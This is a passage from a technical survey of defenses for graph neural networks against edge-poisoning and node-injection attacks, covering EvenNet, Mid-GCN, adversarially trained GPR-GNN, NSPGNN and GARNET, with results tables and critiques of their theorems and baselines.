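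*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) found that Chen and colleagues' objective works less well when features are discrete, such as the presence or absence of words. This is probably because the objective relies on the substitute model's gradients. The paper's own attack kept node-level homophily close to the original for both discrete and continuous features. However, the paper says that preserving homophily while also improving the attack on undefended models is still an open problem, so the trade-off that Chen and colleagues found in 2022 remained.

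## EvenNet: using only neighbors an even number of steps away

Using a similarity filter means choosing which neighbors to trust, and an attacker can exploit that choice by injecting suitable nodes. *EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the choice by keeping every edge, and it learns only from nodes an even number of steps away.

The idea comes from balance theory, a theory of social relations in which the friend of a friend and the enemy of an enemy are both friends. In the marketplace from the earlier sections, a seller's direct neighbors are all buyers, but the buyers' other partners are all sellers. In a citation network, papers two steps apart also tend to share a topic. Nodes two steps apart therefore tend to be similar in both graphs, even though direct neighbors tend to be similar only in the citation network. This is why EvenNet doesn't need to assume that genuine edges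 join similar nodes.

### Graph filters

Suppose two nodes share an edge and have the values 3 and 1. The pair (3, 1) is the sum of a common part, (2, 2), and a difference, (1, −1). If each node adds its neighbor's value to its own, the result is (4, 4), and the difference is gone. This is a low-pass filter, which smooths values across neighbors. If each node instead subtracts its neighbor's value from its own, the result is (2, −2), and the common part is gone. This is a high-pass filter, which brings out differences between neighbors.

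A larger graph has more such patterns, as many as it has nodes. Each has a frequency λ between 0 and 2, which is an eigenvalue of the matrix I − P, where

$$P = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

is a GCN's normalized adjacency matrix without the added 1s on the diagonal. Patterns with λ near 0 hardly change between neighbors, while a pattern with λ = 2 flips its sign across every edge. A filter multiplies each pattern by a number g(λ). In the example with two nodes, adding gives g(λ) = 2 − λ and subtracting gives g(λ) = λ.

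Class labels are also a pattern on the graph. On Cora they change little between neighbors, so a low-pass filter such as a GCN preserves them. In the marketplace they flip across every edge, so a high-pass filter would preserve them better.

A polynomial filter can take either shape. It combines information from several distances:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k P^k H$$

H holds what an MLP computes from each node's own features, and P^k H collects information along walks of k steps. *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced GPR-GNN, which learns the weights w_k from the training labels. It learned very different weights on Cora and on Texas, a small heterophilous network of web pages. Fitting the weights to the training graph is a risk if the graph later changes. GPR-GNN did badly under Nettack on FB100.

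### The even-order filter

EvenNet is GPR-GNN without the odd powers of P:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2 \rfloor} w_k P^{2k} H, \qquad g(\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2 \rfloor} w_k (1-\lambda)^{2k}$$

Because every power of 1 − λ is even, g(λ) = g(2 − λ). The simplest case, g(λ) = (1 − λ)², equals 1 at λ = 0, 0 at λ = 1 and 1 again at λ = 2. The filter therefore treats a pattern that is constant across edges the same as one that flips across every edge.

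The rule doesn't exclude direct neighbors completely. In a triangle, each node's neighbors can also be reached in two steps. Some two-step walks return to their starting node, so P² includes some of the node's own features.

### How often two-step neighbors share a class

Take two equally large classes and suppose that a share h of every node's neighbors belongs to its own class. A two-step walk ends in the class where it began if both steps stay within a class or both cross over:

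$$p_2 = h^2 + (1-h)^2$$

With C classes and cross-class edges spread evenly among the others, a walk that leaves its class has only one chance in C − 1 of returning when it crosses again, so

$$p_2 = h^2 + \frac{(1-h)^2}{C-1}$$

| h | Two-step agreement, 2 classes | Two-step agreement, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
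| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Chance level | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With two classes, two-step neighbors are as informative about a node's class at h = 0.1 as at h = 0.9, and uninformative at h = 0.5. With five classes, they are uninformative at h = 0.2 and only slightly informative below it. Two-step agreement would be 0.502 on FB100 and 0.205 on Snap Patents, both close to chance, so two-step neighbors would add almost no information on either dataset.

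The result is better when each class has its own pattern of neighbors. In the circular version of Cora, the added edges joined each class only to the two classes next to it, so a walk along two of these edges ends in the class where it started half the time, compared with one time in seven by chance.

The table also shows a weakness on homophilous graphs. If an attack on a two-class graph lowers h from 0.9 to 0.8, two-step agreement falls 14 points, from 0.82 to 0.68, while direct agreement falls 10. Starting from 0.9, two-step agreement falls by less than direct agreement only if the attack pushes h below 0.6.

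### The theory and its assumptions

Theorem 1 in the EvenNet paper covers two classes and assumes that h is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Label agreement over k steps is (1 + (2h − 1)^k) / 2. Averaged over h, this is one half for any odd k, which is no better than chance, and two thirds for k = 2. Removing the odd terms from a filter therefore makes its class signal vary less without weakening it on average.

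This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about h. The owner of a citation network knows that h is high, and an attack that changes 20% of the edges leaves h well above chance. Direct neighbors then still provide useful evidence, and EvenNet discards some of it.

By Theorem 3, an even-order filter trained on a homophilous graph and used on a heterophilous one, or the reverse, has a smaller difference in loss between the two graphs than a filter with all powers. The theorem assumes that both graphs have a pattern with λ = 2. A connected graph has one only if it contains no cycles of odd length, so a single triangle rules it out. The theorem also assumes that the strength of the labels' pattern steadily falls as λ increases on the homophilous graph and steadily rises on the heterophilous one. For graphs that don't reach λ = 2, Lei and colleagues suggest centering the polynomial on the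 median frequency, although EvenNet centers it on 1.

The EvenNet paper gives the example of two rings with the same number of nodes. In one, all nodes belong to the same class, and in the other the classes alternate. A filter can have the same loss on both only if g(0) = g(2), which is true of every even-order filter. But a small difference in loss doesn't mean the loss is small, because a filter can do equally badly on both graphs.

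### Training on one kind of graph and testing on the other

Lei and colleagues first tested EvenNet on synthetic graphs with two classes, 3,000 nodes and about five neighbors per node. They trained each model on one graph and tested it on another whose edges were equally informative but could have the opposite homophily. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Train h = 0.92, test 0.92 | Train 0.92, test 0.08 | Train 0.08, test 0.08 | Train 0.08, test 0.92 |
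|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 57.9 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 59.2 |
| GCN | 75.2 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 77.9 |
| H₂GCN | 76.4 | 54.8 | 76.3 | 55.9 |
| GPR-GNN | 95.9 | 53.5 | 96.0 | 66.5 |
| EvenNet | 95.3 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

EvenNet loses about a point of accuracy when the training and test graphs have similar homophily, and hardly any when their homophily differs. GPR-GNN is less accurate than the MLP when trained on a homophilous graph and tested on a heterophilous one. In an ablation, Lei and colleagues kept the odd powers but penalized their weights. On graphs with weaker homophily (0.82 in training, 0.18 in testing), this version reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for GPR-GNN and 82.6% for EvenNet.

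The experiment confirms the theory under nearly ideal conditions, with two classes and a complete reversal of homophily. Attackers with realistic budgets can't lower a graph's homophily from h = 0.92 to h = 0.08.

### Attacks on homophilous graphs

The next table gives accuracy in percent after two poisoning attacks that each changed 20% of the edges. MinMax is a gradient-based attack that keeps updating its substitute model as it searches for harmful edges. ACM is a homophilous graph with 3,025 nodes and three classes.

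| Model | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack | ACM, Metattack | Cora, MinMax | Citeseer, MinMax | ACM, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 58.6 | 62.9 | 85.7 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 85.7 |
| GCN | 63.8 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 68.3 | 63.4 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| GNNGuard | 76.0 | 68.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 75.3 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
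| GPR-GNN | 76.3 | 69.6 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 88.2 |
| EvenNet | 77.7 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 89.8 |

EvenNet is the best model in every column and, unlike GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, never falls below the MLP. GNNGuard does particularly badly on ACM, scoring about 20 points or more below the MLP even though the graph's h is 0.82.

However, GPR-GNN is only 0.7 to 1.6 points behind EvenNet, so most of the robustness doesn't come from dropping the odd steps. Lei and colleagues report only mean accuracy in the NeurIPS version. The standard deviations in the longer version are often around 1 point, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain.

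The homophily ratios after the attacks help explain why the gap is so small. Metattack lowered h to 0.42 in the training part of Cora but only to 0.70 in the test part, so the model was trained on less homophilous neighborhoods than it was tested on. With seven classes, though, 0.42 is still far above the chance level of 0.14. An edge in the training part was still evidence that two nodes shared a label, so training did not push GPR-GNN toward weights with the wrong sign.

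Two-step agreement was 0.52 in the training part and 0.65 in the test part, a gap of 13 points, compared with 28 for one-step agreement. The formula predicts only about 0.23 for the training part. It assumes that all nodes have the same mix of neighbors, but uneven mixes raise two-step agreement, so real graphs may suit EvenNet better than the formula suggests. Under MinMax the advantage was small, with a gap of 32 points for two steps and 38 for one.

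EvenNet's lead was larger under DICE, an attack applied after training that deletes same-class edges and adds cross-class ones at random. With changes equal to 120% of ACM's edge count, EvenNet's accuracy was 88.7% and GPR-GNN's was 63.4%. An attacker who can make that many changes can reverse the graph's homophily, which is the situation the theory describes. The MLP would still have scored about 86%, so even here EvenNet gained only about 3 points from using the edges.

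Lei and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' injection attacks, in which the new nodes resemble their targets. On Citeseer, EvenNet with layer normalization kept about 71% accuracy, compared with 56% to 58% for a faster version of GNNGuard. EvenNet doesn't check similarity, so resembling the target gives an attacker no special advantage. On ogbn-arxiv, however, GNNGuard scored 10 points higher than EvenNet under one of the two attacks tested.

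### Heterophilous graphs, clean and attacked

On clean heterophilous graphs, EvenNet is usually slightly behind GPR-GNN. The table gives accuracy in percent with 60% of the nodes used for training.

| Model | Chameleon | Squirrel | Texas | Cornell | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7 | 32.3 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 41.3 |
| GCN | 63.3 | 46.4 | 80.7 | 74.1 | 34.2 |
| GPR-GNN | 67.1 | 51.9 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 41.6 |
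| EvenNet | 66.1 | 49.8 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 40.5 |

EvenNet beats the MLP by 17 to 19 points on Chameleon and Squirrel. But these are the original versions of the datasets, which contain duplicate articles with the same links. Duplicates are two steps apart through every neighbor they share, so EvenNet can easily benefit from the leak they create between training and test data. On the other three graphs, EvenNet is at most 4 points above the MLP, and on one of them, Actor, it is slightly below.

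An appendix adds one attack on heterophilous graphs, MinMax with a 20% budget. EvenNet lost most of its advantage from using the edges, scoring 52.9% on Chameleon and 33.2% on Squirrel against 48.8% and 30.3% for the MLP. The faster GNNGuard scored 45.3% and 27.3%, below the MLP on both graphs. GPR-GNN was 2.5 points behind EvenNet on Chameleon and less than 1 point behind on Squirrel.

Lei and colleagues attribute the small differences on Squirrel to "an almost useless graph structure". But in their results on the clean graph, GPR-GNN beat the MLP by almost 20 points, so the edges became nearly useless only after the attack.

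### An attacker who knows the rule

Lei and colleagues describe no attack designed for EvenNet. They computed the Metattack and MinMax edge changes on a GCN, and DICE chooses edges at random. The accuracies they report are therefore upper limits on what EvenNet would achieve against an attacker who knows that it ignores direct neighbors.

Such an attacker would choose which nodes to link to the target based on those nodes' neighbors. Suppose the target is a seller with five buyers, and the attacker adds a false edge to another seller with five buyers. The second seller's buyers are now two steps from the target, and a random two-step walk from the target ends at one of them about 14% of the time. The attacker would need eight such edges, more than the target's five genuine ones, for the walk to end at a buyer more than half the time. On a homophilous graph, the attacker would link the target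 to a well-connected node of another class, whose neighbors mostly belong to that class too.

By contrast, when Nettack attacks a GCN, it tends to link the target to nodes with one or two neighbors, which adds few new two-step neighbors. An attack transferred from a GCN could therefore make EvenNet look more robust than it is.

### Mid-pass filtering

Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, argue for almost the opposite filter. Their model, Mid-GCN, is supposed to keep the frequencies around λ = 1, which EvenNet's simplest filter removes. One layer computes

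$$Z = (\alpha I - P)(I + P)XW$$

With α = 1, the response is g(λ) = λ(2 − λ), which peaks at λ = 1 and is 0 at λ = 0 and λ = 2. Huang and colleagues argue that changing an edge shifts the middle frequencies least. On Cora, Metattack with a 25% budget changed the average distance between connected nodes' representations by 2.7% in Mid-GCN and 5.4% in a GCN, among nodes with more than ten neighbors. However, stable distances don't guarantee that nodes are classified correctly.

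The mid-pass filter meets EvenNet's condition on the two rings, g(0) = g(2), but both values are 0. The labels' pattern on the rings lies entirely at λ = 0 or λ = 2, so the filter removes it from both graphs and fails equally on each.

In the experiments, Huang and colleagues tuned α and used 0.5 on Cora. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$(0.5\,I - P)(I + P) = 0.5\,I - 0.5\,P - P^2$$

Like EvenNet, the tuned filter relies mainly on nodes two steps away, which have the largest weight. Direct neighbors have half that weight, with the same sign. The response is −1 at λ = 0 but peaks at only about 0.56 in the middle, so smooth patterns pass through most strongly and the filter is not really mid-pass. The filter reverses the sign of these patterns, which the trainable weights W can undo.

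Mid-GCN scored 76.6% on Cora after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, compared with 73.3% for Pro-GNN and 59.6% for a GCN. GPR-GNN scored only 61.8% in this comparison, but 76.3% in Lei and colleagues' test with the same attack, budget and graph. Because one model's score differed by 14.5 points between papers, the small leads within each paper are hard to trust.

The only heterophilous graph in the study is Film, an actor network that other papers call Actor. Mid-GCN scored 34.3% on the clean graph and 33.2% after Metattack with a 25% budget, while a GCN scored 27.8% and 25.4%. For Film, Huang and colleagues set α to 2, which they say makes the filter low-pass. They don't test an MLP, which would ignore the edges. In the EvenNet paper, an MLP beat the GCN on this network by 7.1 points, slightly more than Mid-GCN's 6.5-point lead on the clean graph in Huang and colleagues' study. Mid-GCN's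 accuracy on Film may therefore depend little on the edges.

### Filters trained on attacked graphs

EvenNet fixes in advance which distances a filter may use. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* instead leaves the weights for all distances free and trains them on attacked graphs. Its evaluation used attacks adapted to each model, which give stronger evidence of robustness than the transferred attacks used to test EvenNet and Mid-GCN.

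The table gives accuracy in percent under LR-BCD, an attack made after training. The attack can change at most half as many edges at a node as the node has neighbors, and its total budget was 25% of the edges of the attacked nodes. The synthetic graph has two classes and an h of about 0.19. Squirrel is the version without duplicates.

| Model | Cora-ML, clean → attacked | Synthetic, clean → attacked | Squirrel, clean → attacked |
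|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5 → 48.5 | 62.0 → 45.1 | 42.0 → 15.8 |
| GPR-GNN, normal training | 83.5 → 57.0 | 86.5 → 59.6 | 40.0 → 28.4 |
| GPR-GNN, trained on attacks | 83.3 → 74.4 | 85.5 → 67.0 | 37.8 → 33.8 |

Training on attacks made GPR-GNN more robust on all three graphs and lowered its clean accuracy by about 2 points at most. With normal training, the same architecture lost 26 points on Cora-ML, so its good results in the EvenNet paper don't show that it can withstand an adaptive attack.

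The table lacks a features-only baseline, and the gains on the heterophilous graphs look less impressive when compared with one. The synthetic features come from two normal distributions whose centers are 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the best possible classifier without edges would be right about 77% of the time. That is 10 points higher than the accuracy of the adversarially trained GPR-GNN under attack. On the cleaned Squirrel, an MLP scored 38.3% in the results listed earlier, which is also higher than GPR-GNN's accuracy under attack.

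The limit on changes per node affected what the filter learned. An attacker limited only by a total budget of 5% can make 798 changes on Cora-ML, enough to replace entire neighborhoods, since the average node has fewer than six neighbors. GPR-GNN trained against such attacks on a small social network learned to ignore the edges almost completely. On Citeseer, its filter changed from low-pass to high-pass, and its weights resembled those learned on graphs whose edges carry no information. With a limit per node, the filter on Citeseer stayed low-pass and the model kept using each node's neighbors.

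In earlier studies of adversarial training, the training graph included the test nodes, so a model could memorize its predictions for them on the clean graph and be unaffected by later attacks. When the researchers trained GPR-GNN with this setup on Cora, using another model's predictions as extra labels, its accuracy hardly changed under severe attacks because it behaved like an MLP that had memorized the predictions. For the results in the table, they kept the test nodes out of the training graph.

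## NSPGNN: comparing neighborhoods instead of single nodes

EvenNet keeps every edge and never compares nodes. NSPGNN, short for Neighbor Similarity Preserving Graph Neural Network, does compare them, but by their surroundings instead of their own features. Yulin Zhu and colleagues proposed it in January 2024 after a surprising measurement on Squirrel. Attacks on that graph lowered a GNN's accuracy, as expected, but raised the homophily ratio. On citation networks, attacks lower it. (This is not the Zhu of the 2022 theorem about node degrees.)

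### A homophily ratio that rises under attack

The measurement seems to conflict with the 2022 experiment, in which every edge that Nettack added joined two nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes. Part of the conflict arises because that result uses the GCN's labels, while Yulin Zhu and colleagues count same-class edges by true label. By true label, the edges added to Snap Patents in the 2022 experiment were also more homophilous than the original graph.

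Chance has to be ruled out too. If an attacker adds a share p of the original number of edges, and a fraction q of the new edges stay within a class, the ratio becomes

$$h' = \frac{h + pq}{1+p}$$

The table applies this to an attack that adds 25% more edges, assuming equally large classes. For Texas, it uses a ratio of 0.06.

| Graph | Classes | h before | All new edges cross-class | New edges random | All new edges same-class |
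|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Squirrel | 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Snap Patents | 5 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Texas | 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The paper plots a rise in Squirrel's homophily ratio without giving the values, so its size is uncertain, but randomly added edges would leave the ratio almost unchanged. Raising it to 0.25 would require about 37% of the new edges to join articles in the same traffic class.

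Misclassified partners could raise the ratio. Suppose the attacker's substitute model classifies 40% of Squirrel's articles correctly, and the attacker links a target in class A to articles that the model puts in class B. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong classes, 15% of those articles would really belong to A, which is too few to raise the ratio. But Squirrel's classes are levels of traffic, and a model probably confuses neighboring levels more often than distant ones. If all its errors fell on the two levels next to B, and A were one of them, the share would be 30%. Snap Patents' classes are time periods, and the GCN classified 26.7% of its nodes correctly. The same arithmetic there gives 18% for even errors and 37% for adjacent ones, compared with Nettack's actual figure of 35%.

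Node degrees are a less likely explanation. Under the 2022 theorem, same-class edges can be the harmful ones when both nodes have many neighbors, and Squirrel's articles have about 83 on average. But Squirrel's homophily ratio of 0.22 is slightly above the chance level of 0.20, so under the theorem harmful changes should lower homophily. With 83 neighbors on each side, same-class edges would be the harmful ones only if the ratio were below about 0.18. Some articles are surely below that, but the theorem assumes that every node has the same mix of neighbors.

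*Refining Latent Homophilic Structures over Heterophilic Graphs for Robust Graph Convolution Networks* also reports contrary evidence, from three attacks on Squirrel that went with more heterophily, measured as the share of a node's neighbors that belong to other classes. Under the attacks, this share was 0.11, 0.13 and 0.17 higher than among the training nodes, and accuracy fell by 19, 21 and 29 points. However, one attack adds cross-class edges by design and another builds a very different test graph, so only the remaining one, a poisoning attack, is much evidence of what an attacker would choose. This measure also counts every article once, while the homophily ratio counts every edge once and therefore depends mostly on articles with hundreds of links. An attack that gave cross-class edges to sparsely linked articles and same-class edges to heavily linked ones would raise both measures.

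*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the observation. It claims that attacks invert a graph's connection pattern, adding dissimilar neighbors where neighbors are alike and similar ones where they are not. Its evidence is the feature similarity of edges under MinMax. But random edges would have much the same effect. They lower a high homophily ratio and raise a very low one, as the rows for Cora and Texas show, and they move average feature similarity toward that of random pairs. Calling this an inversion would be better justified if the graph passed the chance level, or at least moved toward it faster than it would with random edges.

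### Own features and neighborhood features on Chameleon

Yulin Zhu and colleagues attacked Chameleon with Metattack and MinMax, then measured the cosine similarity between the two nodes of each edge. They did this with the nodes' own features (X), the summed features of their neighbors (AX), and the features two steps away (A²X). With the nodes' own features, attack edges and genuine edges had nearly the same distribution of scores. With one-step and two-step features, the attack edges scored far lower on average.

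One plausible reason that comparing neighborhoods works better is that it averages out noise. Suppose an article's features have a part that it shares with other articles on its subject and a random part with nine times the squared length. Two articles on the same subject then have a cosine similarity of about 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and two articles on unrelated subjects have about 0. If individual scores scatter by more than 0.1, no threshold separates the two groups. If we instead sum the features of 30 neighbors for each article, all on that article's subject, the random parts mostly cancel and the similarity rises to 1 / (1 + 9/30) = 0.77, while unrelated articles stay near 0.

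The comparison works even if linked articles have different traffic, because it only requires that links follow subjects. An attacker's new edge also changes it little, since it adds one article to a sum over 30. On Cora, where each paper has about four neighbors, one edge matters much more, but the NSPGNN paper reports that neighborhood similarity still separates attack edges from genuine ones.

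At five and ten steps, the two distributions on Chameleon overlapped again because the neighborhoods had grown so large that they all looked alike. The model therefore uses only one and two steps.

Neighborhood similarity can also be higher for attack edges than for genuine ones. In the marketplace, a seller's neighbors are buyers and a buyer's neighbors are sellers, so the two ends of every genuine edge have dissimilar neighborhoods. If an attacker links two sellers, both are surrounded by buyers, so their neighborhoods are more similar than those at the ends of any genuine edge. The same is true of two-hop neighborhoods, because a seller's contains sellers and a buyer's contains buyers. A filter that deleted edges between dissimilar neighborhoods would fail here in the same way as GCN-Jaccard.

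### The theorem and its gaps

Yulin Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why attackers link nodes with dissimilar neighborhoods. It concerns a GCN without nonlinearities, which predicts class probabilities S = softmax(Â^τ X W), where τ is the number of layers and W the weights. The derivation has three steps:

- For each node, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the class scores is S − Y, the predicted probabilities minus the true label written as 0s and 1s.
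- A training step changes the weights in proportion to the loss gradient. This changes the scores in proportion to K(S − Y), where K holds the similarity between every pair of neighborhoods.
- Multiplying the two gives the change in the attack loss, which is the negative of the classification loss.

$$d\mathcal{L}_{atk} \propto -\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$$

K_ij is the similarity between the neighborhoods of nodes i and j, measured as a dot product rather than a cosine, and δ_i is node i's prediction error divided by its number of neighbors. The researchers conclude from the minus sign that the attacker prefers pairs with a low K_ij.

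The conclusion does not account for the errors. Take two classes and a node of the first class that the model classifies correctly with 70% confidence, so its error is (−0.3, 0.3). A second node of the same class, classified correctly with 60% confidence, has the error (−0.4, 0.4). The dot product of the errors is 0.24, so a higher similarity K_ij between the nodes lowers the expression. If the second node belongs to the other class, its error is (0.4, −0.4) and the dot product is −0.24, so a higher similarity raises the expression. The effect of K_ij therefore depends on whether the two nodes share a class, which a defender doesn't know.

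A bigger gap between the formula and the attack is that the derivation changes the weights and keeps the graph fixed, while an attacker changes the graph. Finding the most damaging edge would require differentiating with respect to the edges. The full sum is also the squared length of the weight gradient, which, without a weight penalty, is zero for the training nodes once training has converged. The minus sign comes from writing the training step as one that increases the loss. With ordinary gradient descent, it would be a plus.

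The evidence that attacks favor dissimilar neighborhoods therefore comes from the measurements on Chameleon and Cora. This pattern may well hold for attacks computed on a GCN, but the theorem doesn't establish it for every graph, and it should fail on the marketplace graph.

### How NSPGNN uses the similarities

NSPGNN doesn't delete suspicious edges. It builds new graphs and passes messages along those:

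1. It computes AX and A²X from the graph it receives, attacked or not, and the cosine similarity of every pair of nodes for each.
2. For each of the two, it links every node to the k₁ nodes with the most similar neighborhoods. These are the positive graphs.
3. It also links every node to the k₂ nodes with the least similar neighborhoods, which gives two negative graphs.
4. A small network looks at each node's current vector and decides how to weight the one-step and two-step versions.
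5. Each layer adds up three parts, with separate trainable weights for each:

$$H' = \sigma\big(HW_s + \hat{A}^{p}HW_o + (I-\hat{A}^{n})HW_d\big)$$

Here Â^p is the mixture of positive graphs and Â^n is the mixture of negative ones. The first part is the node's own vector. The second is a low-pass filter that makes this vector more like those of nodes with similar neighborhoods, and the third is a high-pass filter that pushes it away from those of nodes with dissimilar neighborhoods. The original edges affect the result only through the similarities.

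This makes the model better than the theory behind it. In the marketplace, sellers have similar neighborhoods, so the positive graphs link sellers to sellers and buyers to buyers, and a low-pass filter on those graphs suits the task. NSPGNN assumes that nodes of the same class have similar neighborhoods, which is close to the condition under which Ma and colleagues found that a GCN can use cross-class edges. It doesn't assume that attack edges join dissimilar nodes.

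### Accuracy under attack

Yulin Zhu and colleagues tested the model on three networks of Wikipedia articles (Chameleon, Squirrel and Crocodile) and on Cora, Citeseer and Photo. They used two attacks, Metattack and MinMax, to change 1% to 25% of the edges. They averaged results over ten runs and used validation data to choose k₁ and k₂ between 1 and 30. Metattack ran out of memory on Crocodile. The table gives accuracy in percent with 25% of the edges changed.

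| Model | Chameleon, clean | Metattack | MinMax | Squirrel, clean | Metattack | MinMax | Crocodile, clean | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GNN | 71.0 | 52.3 | 38.4 | 51.3 | 30.2 | 30.5 | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| H₂GCN | 61.7 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 54.7 | 42.7 |
| GARNET | 67.7 | 54.8 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 33.2 | 68.5 | 60.8 |
| NSPGNN, positive graphs only | 72.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 48.6 | 39.6 | 71.9 | 59.1 |
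| NSPGNN | 73.8 | 60.5 | 53.1 | 62.2 | 50.0 | 41.5 | 72.0 | 59.4 |

NSPGNN outperforms the other models in almost every test, and most of its advantage comes from the positive graphs. The exception is Crocodile, where GARNET overtakes it under the heaviest attack. On Squirrel under Metattack, the paper reports a 25% to 34% gain over the second-best model, but these are relative gains over GARNET, which was often not second. At the 1% budget, the second-best model was GBK-GNN, which is designed for heterophilous graphs. It scored 50.6% and NSPGNN scored 57.2%, a relative gain of 13%, or 6.6 percentage points.

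NSPGNN's advantage comes from its higher accuracy without an attack. GARNET lost slightly less accuracy than NSPGNN in all five attack settings. On Squirrel, NSPGNN led GARNET by 14 points without an attack and by 8 under MinMax.

Duplicate nodes may explain part of that starting point. Two articles with the same links have identical AX and A²X, so their similarity is 1 and each is at the top of the other's list in the positive graphs. This makes NSPGNN well suited to exploiting the leak between training and test data. The advantage also survives attacks, because changing one link barely changes a sum over 30 or 80 neighbors. Yulin Zhu and colleagues use the original graphs, including the duplicates, and have no features-only baseline. In the EvenNet experiments, an MLP scored 48.8% on Chameleon in the MinMax test, which would put NSPGNN about 4 points ahead, though the nodes may have been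 split differently.

The baselines also vary a lot between papers. H₂GCN's 34.4% on clean Squirrel is very low. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports 61.2% for the same model on the same graph, about what NSPGNN reaches here.

For the homophilous graphs, the plots show NSPGNN outperforming GCN-Jaccard, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and other defenses at every attack budget and on the clean graphs, but they don't give exact numbers.

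### Imitating a neighborhood

None of these attacks took NSPGNN's rule into account. An attacker who did could manipulate the similarities, but making the target's one-step neighborhood look like another class's would require more false edges than the target has genuine ones, about 31 for an article with 30 neighbors. This is an improvement on filters that compare single nodes.

The two-step version is easier to corrupt. A²X is a plain sum over all two-step walks, so a neighbor with many links contributes more. If a target has 30 neighbors with 30 links each, its sum has 900 terms. A false edge to an article with 1,000 links adds 1,000 more, which is over half of the new total. Dividing by the number of neighbors at each step would prevent this, but the paper's formula doesn't do this. Edges to such hubs are also effective against other models. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*,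 L¹D-RND, which tends to add such edges, made GRAND misclassify 10.9% of its targets on Squirrel with one edge, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for Nettack and three gradient-based attacks. However, L¹D-RND's results varied widely between runs.

An attacker who can inject nodes has a simpler option. Suppose the target has five neighbors. The attacker creates a node and links it to the same five, but not to the target. The two nodes now have identical one-step and two-step neighborhoods, so the positive graphs join them, and the attacker can choose the new node's features. Five such nodes, with 25 edges in total, could fill the target's list if k₁ is 5. The target's own vector would still count, but everything that reached it through the positive graphs would come from the attacker. Nobody seems to have tried this. On a social network, the attacker would only need to create accounts that follow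 the target's neighbors.

### GARNET: rebuilding the graph from its main components

GARNET, by Deng and colleagues, predates NSPGNN by about two years and doesn't use node features to judge edges. Like GCN-SVD, it relies on the strongest components of the adjacency matrix, which attacks such as Nettack and Metattack leave nearly unchanged. GARNET then uses these components to rebuild the rest of the genuine structure, which GCN-SVD discards.

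They first take the r smallest eigenvalues λ of I − P, the matrix from the section on EvenNet, and the corresponding eigenvectors v. Each node gets r coordinates:

$$V = \left[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,v_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,v_r\right]$$

GARNET sets r to about ten times the number of classes. It then links each node to its 30 to 50 nearest nodes in these coordinates and deletes links that contribute little to the likelihood of V under a Gaussian model of the graph. In practice, these are the links that are too long. Any GNN can then train on the resulting graph. The pruning adds about 2 points of accuracy, and the rest of the gain comes from the new graph.

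Deng and colleagues justify the nearest-neighbor step with a theorem that the squared distances between linked nodes in the true graph add up to at most 0.25r. The proof uses an identity that holds only if each node's coordinates are first divided by the square root of its number of neighbors. Without that division, the bound can fail. For a hub with 100 neighbors that have no other links, and r = 1, the squared distances add up to 40.5 instead of at most 0.25. The idea is sound on graphs where nodes have similar numbers of neighbors, but in Squirrel those numbers vary widely.

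GARNET is biased against heterophily even though it doesn't compare features. Its coordinates come from the smoothest patterns, those with the smallest eigenvalues, while the marketplace's classes follow the least smooth one, at λ = 2. A seller and its buyers would therefore get nearly the same coordinates, and the new graph would link sellers to both sellers and buyers, so its edges would be almost uninformative about class, while the original edges were perfectly informative.

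To show that GARNET preserves heterophily, Deng and colleagues report that rebuilding the graph changed the homophily ratio from 0.23 to 0.25 on Chameleon and from 0.22 to 0.26 on Squirrel. With five classes, a random graph would have a ratio of about 0.20, so almost any graph unrelated to the classes would pass this test.

The results are still good. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after poisoning. Nettack changes five edges per target, and Metattack changes 20% of the edges.

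| Model | Chameleon, Nettack | Squirrel, Nettack | Chameleon, Metattack | Squirrel, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GNN | 71.5 → 66.3 | 41.4 → 39.5 | 61.4 → 53.2 | 39.5 → 35.2 |
| GPR-GNN with GNNGuard | 64.9 → 62.2 | 34.2 → 33.4 | 58.0 → 49.9 | 37.5 → 32.7 |
| GPR-GNN with GARNET | 72.9 → 71.8 | 44.9 → 43.6 | 61.1 → 60.0 | 43.4 → 42.0 |
| H₂GCN | 78.4 → 62.2 | 55.4 → 29.6 | 68.5 → 52.7 | 61.2 → 44.8 |
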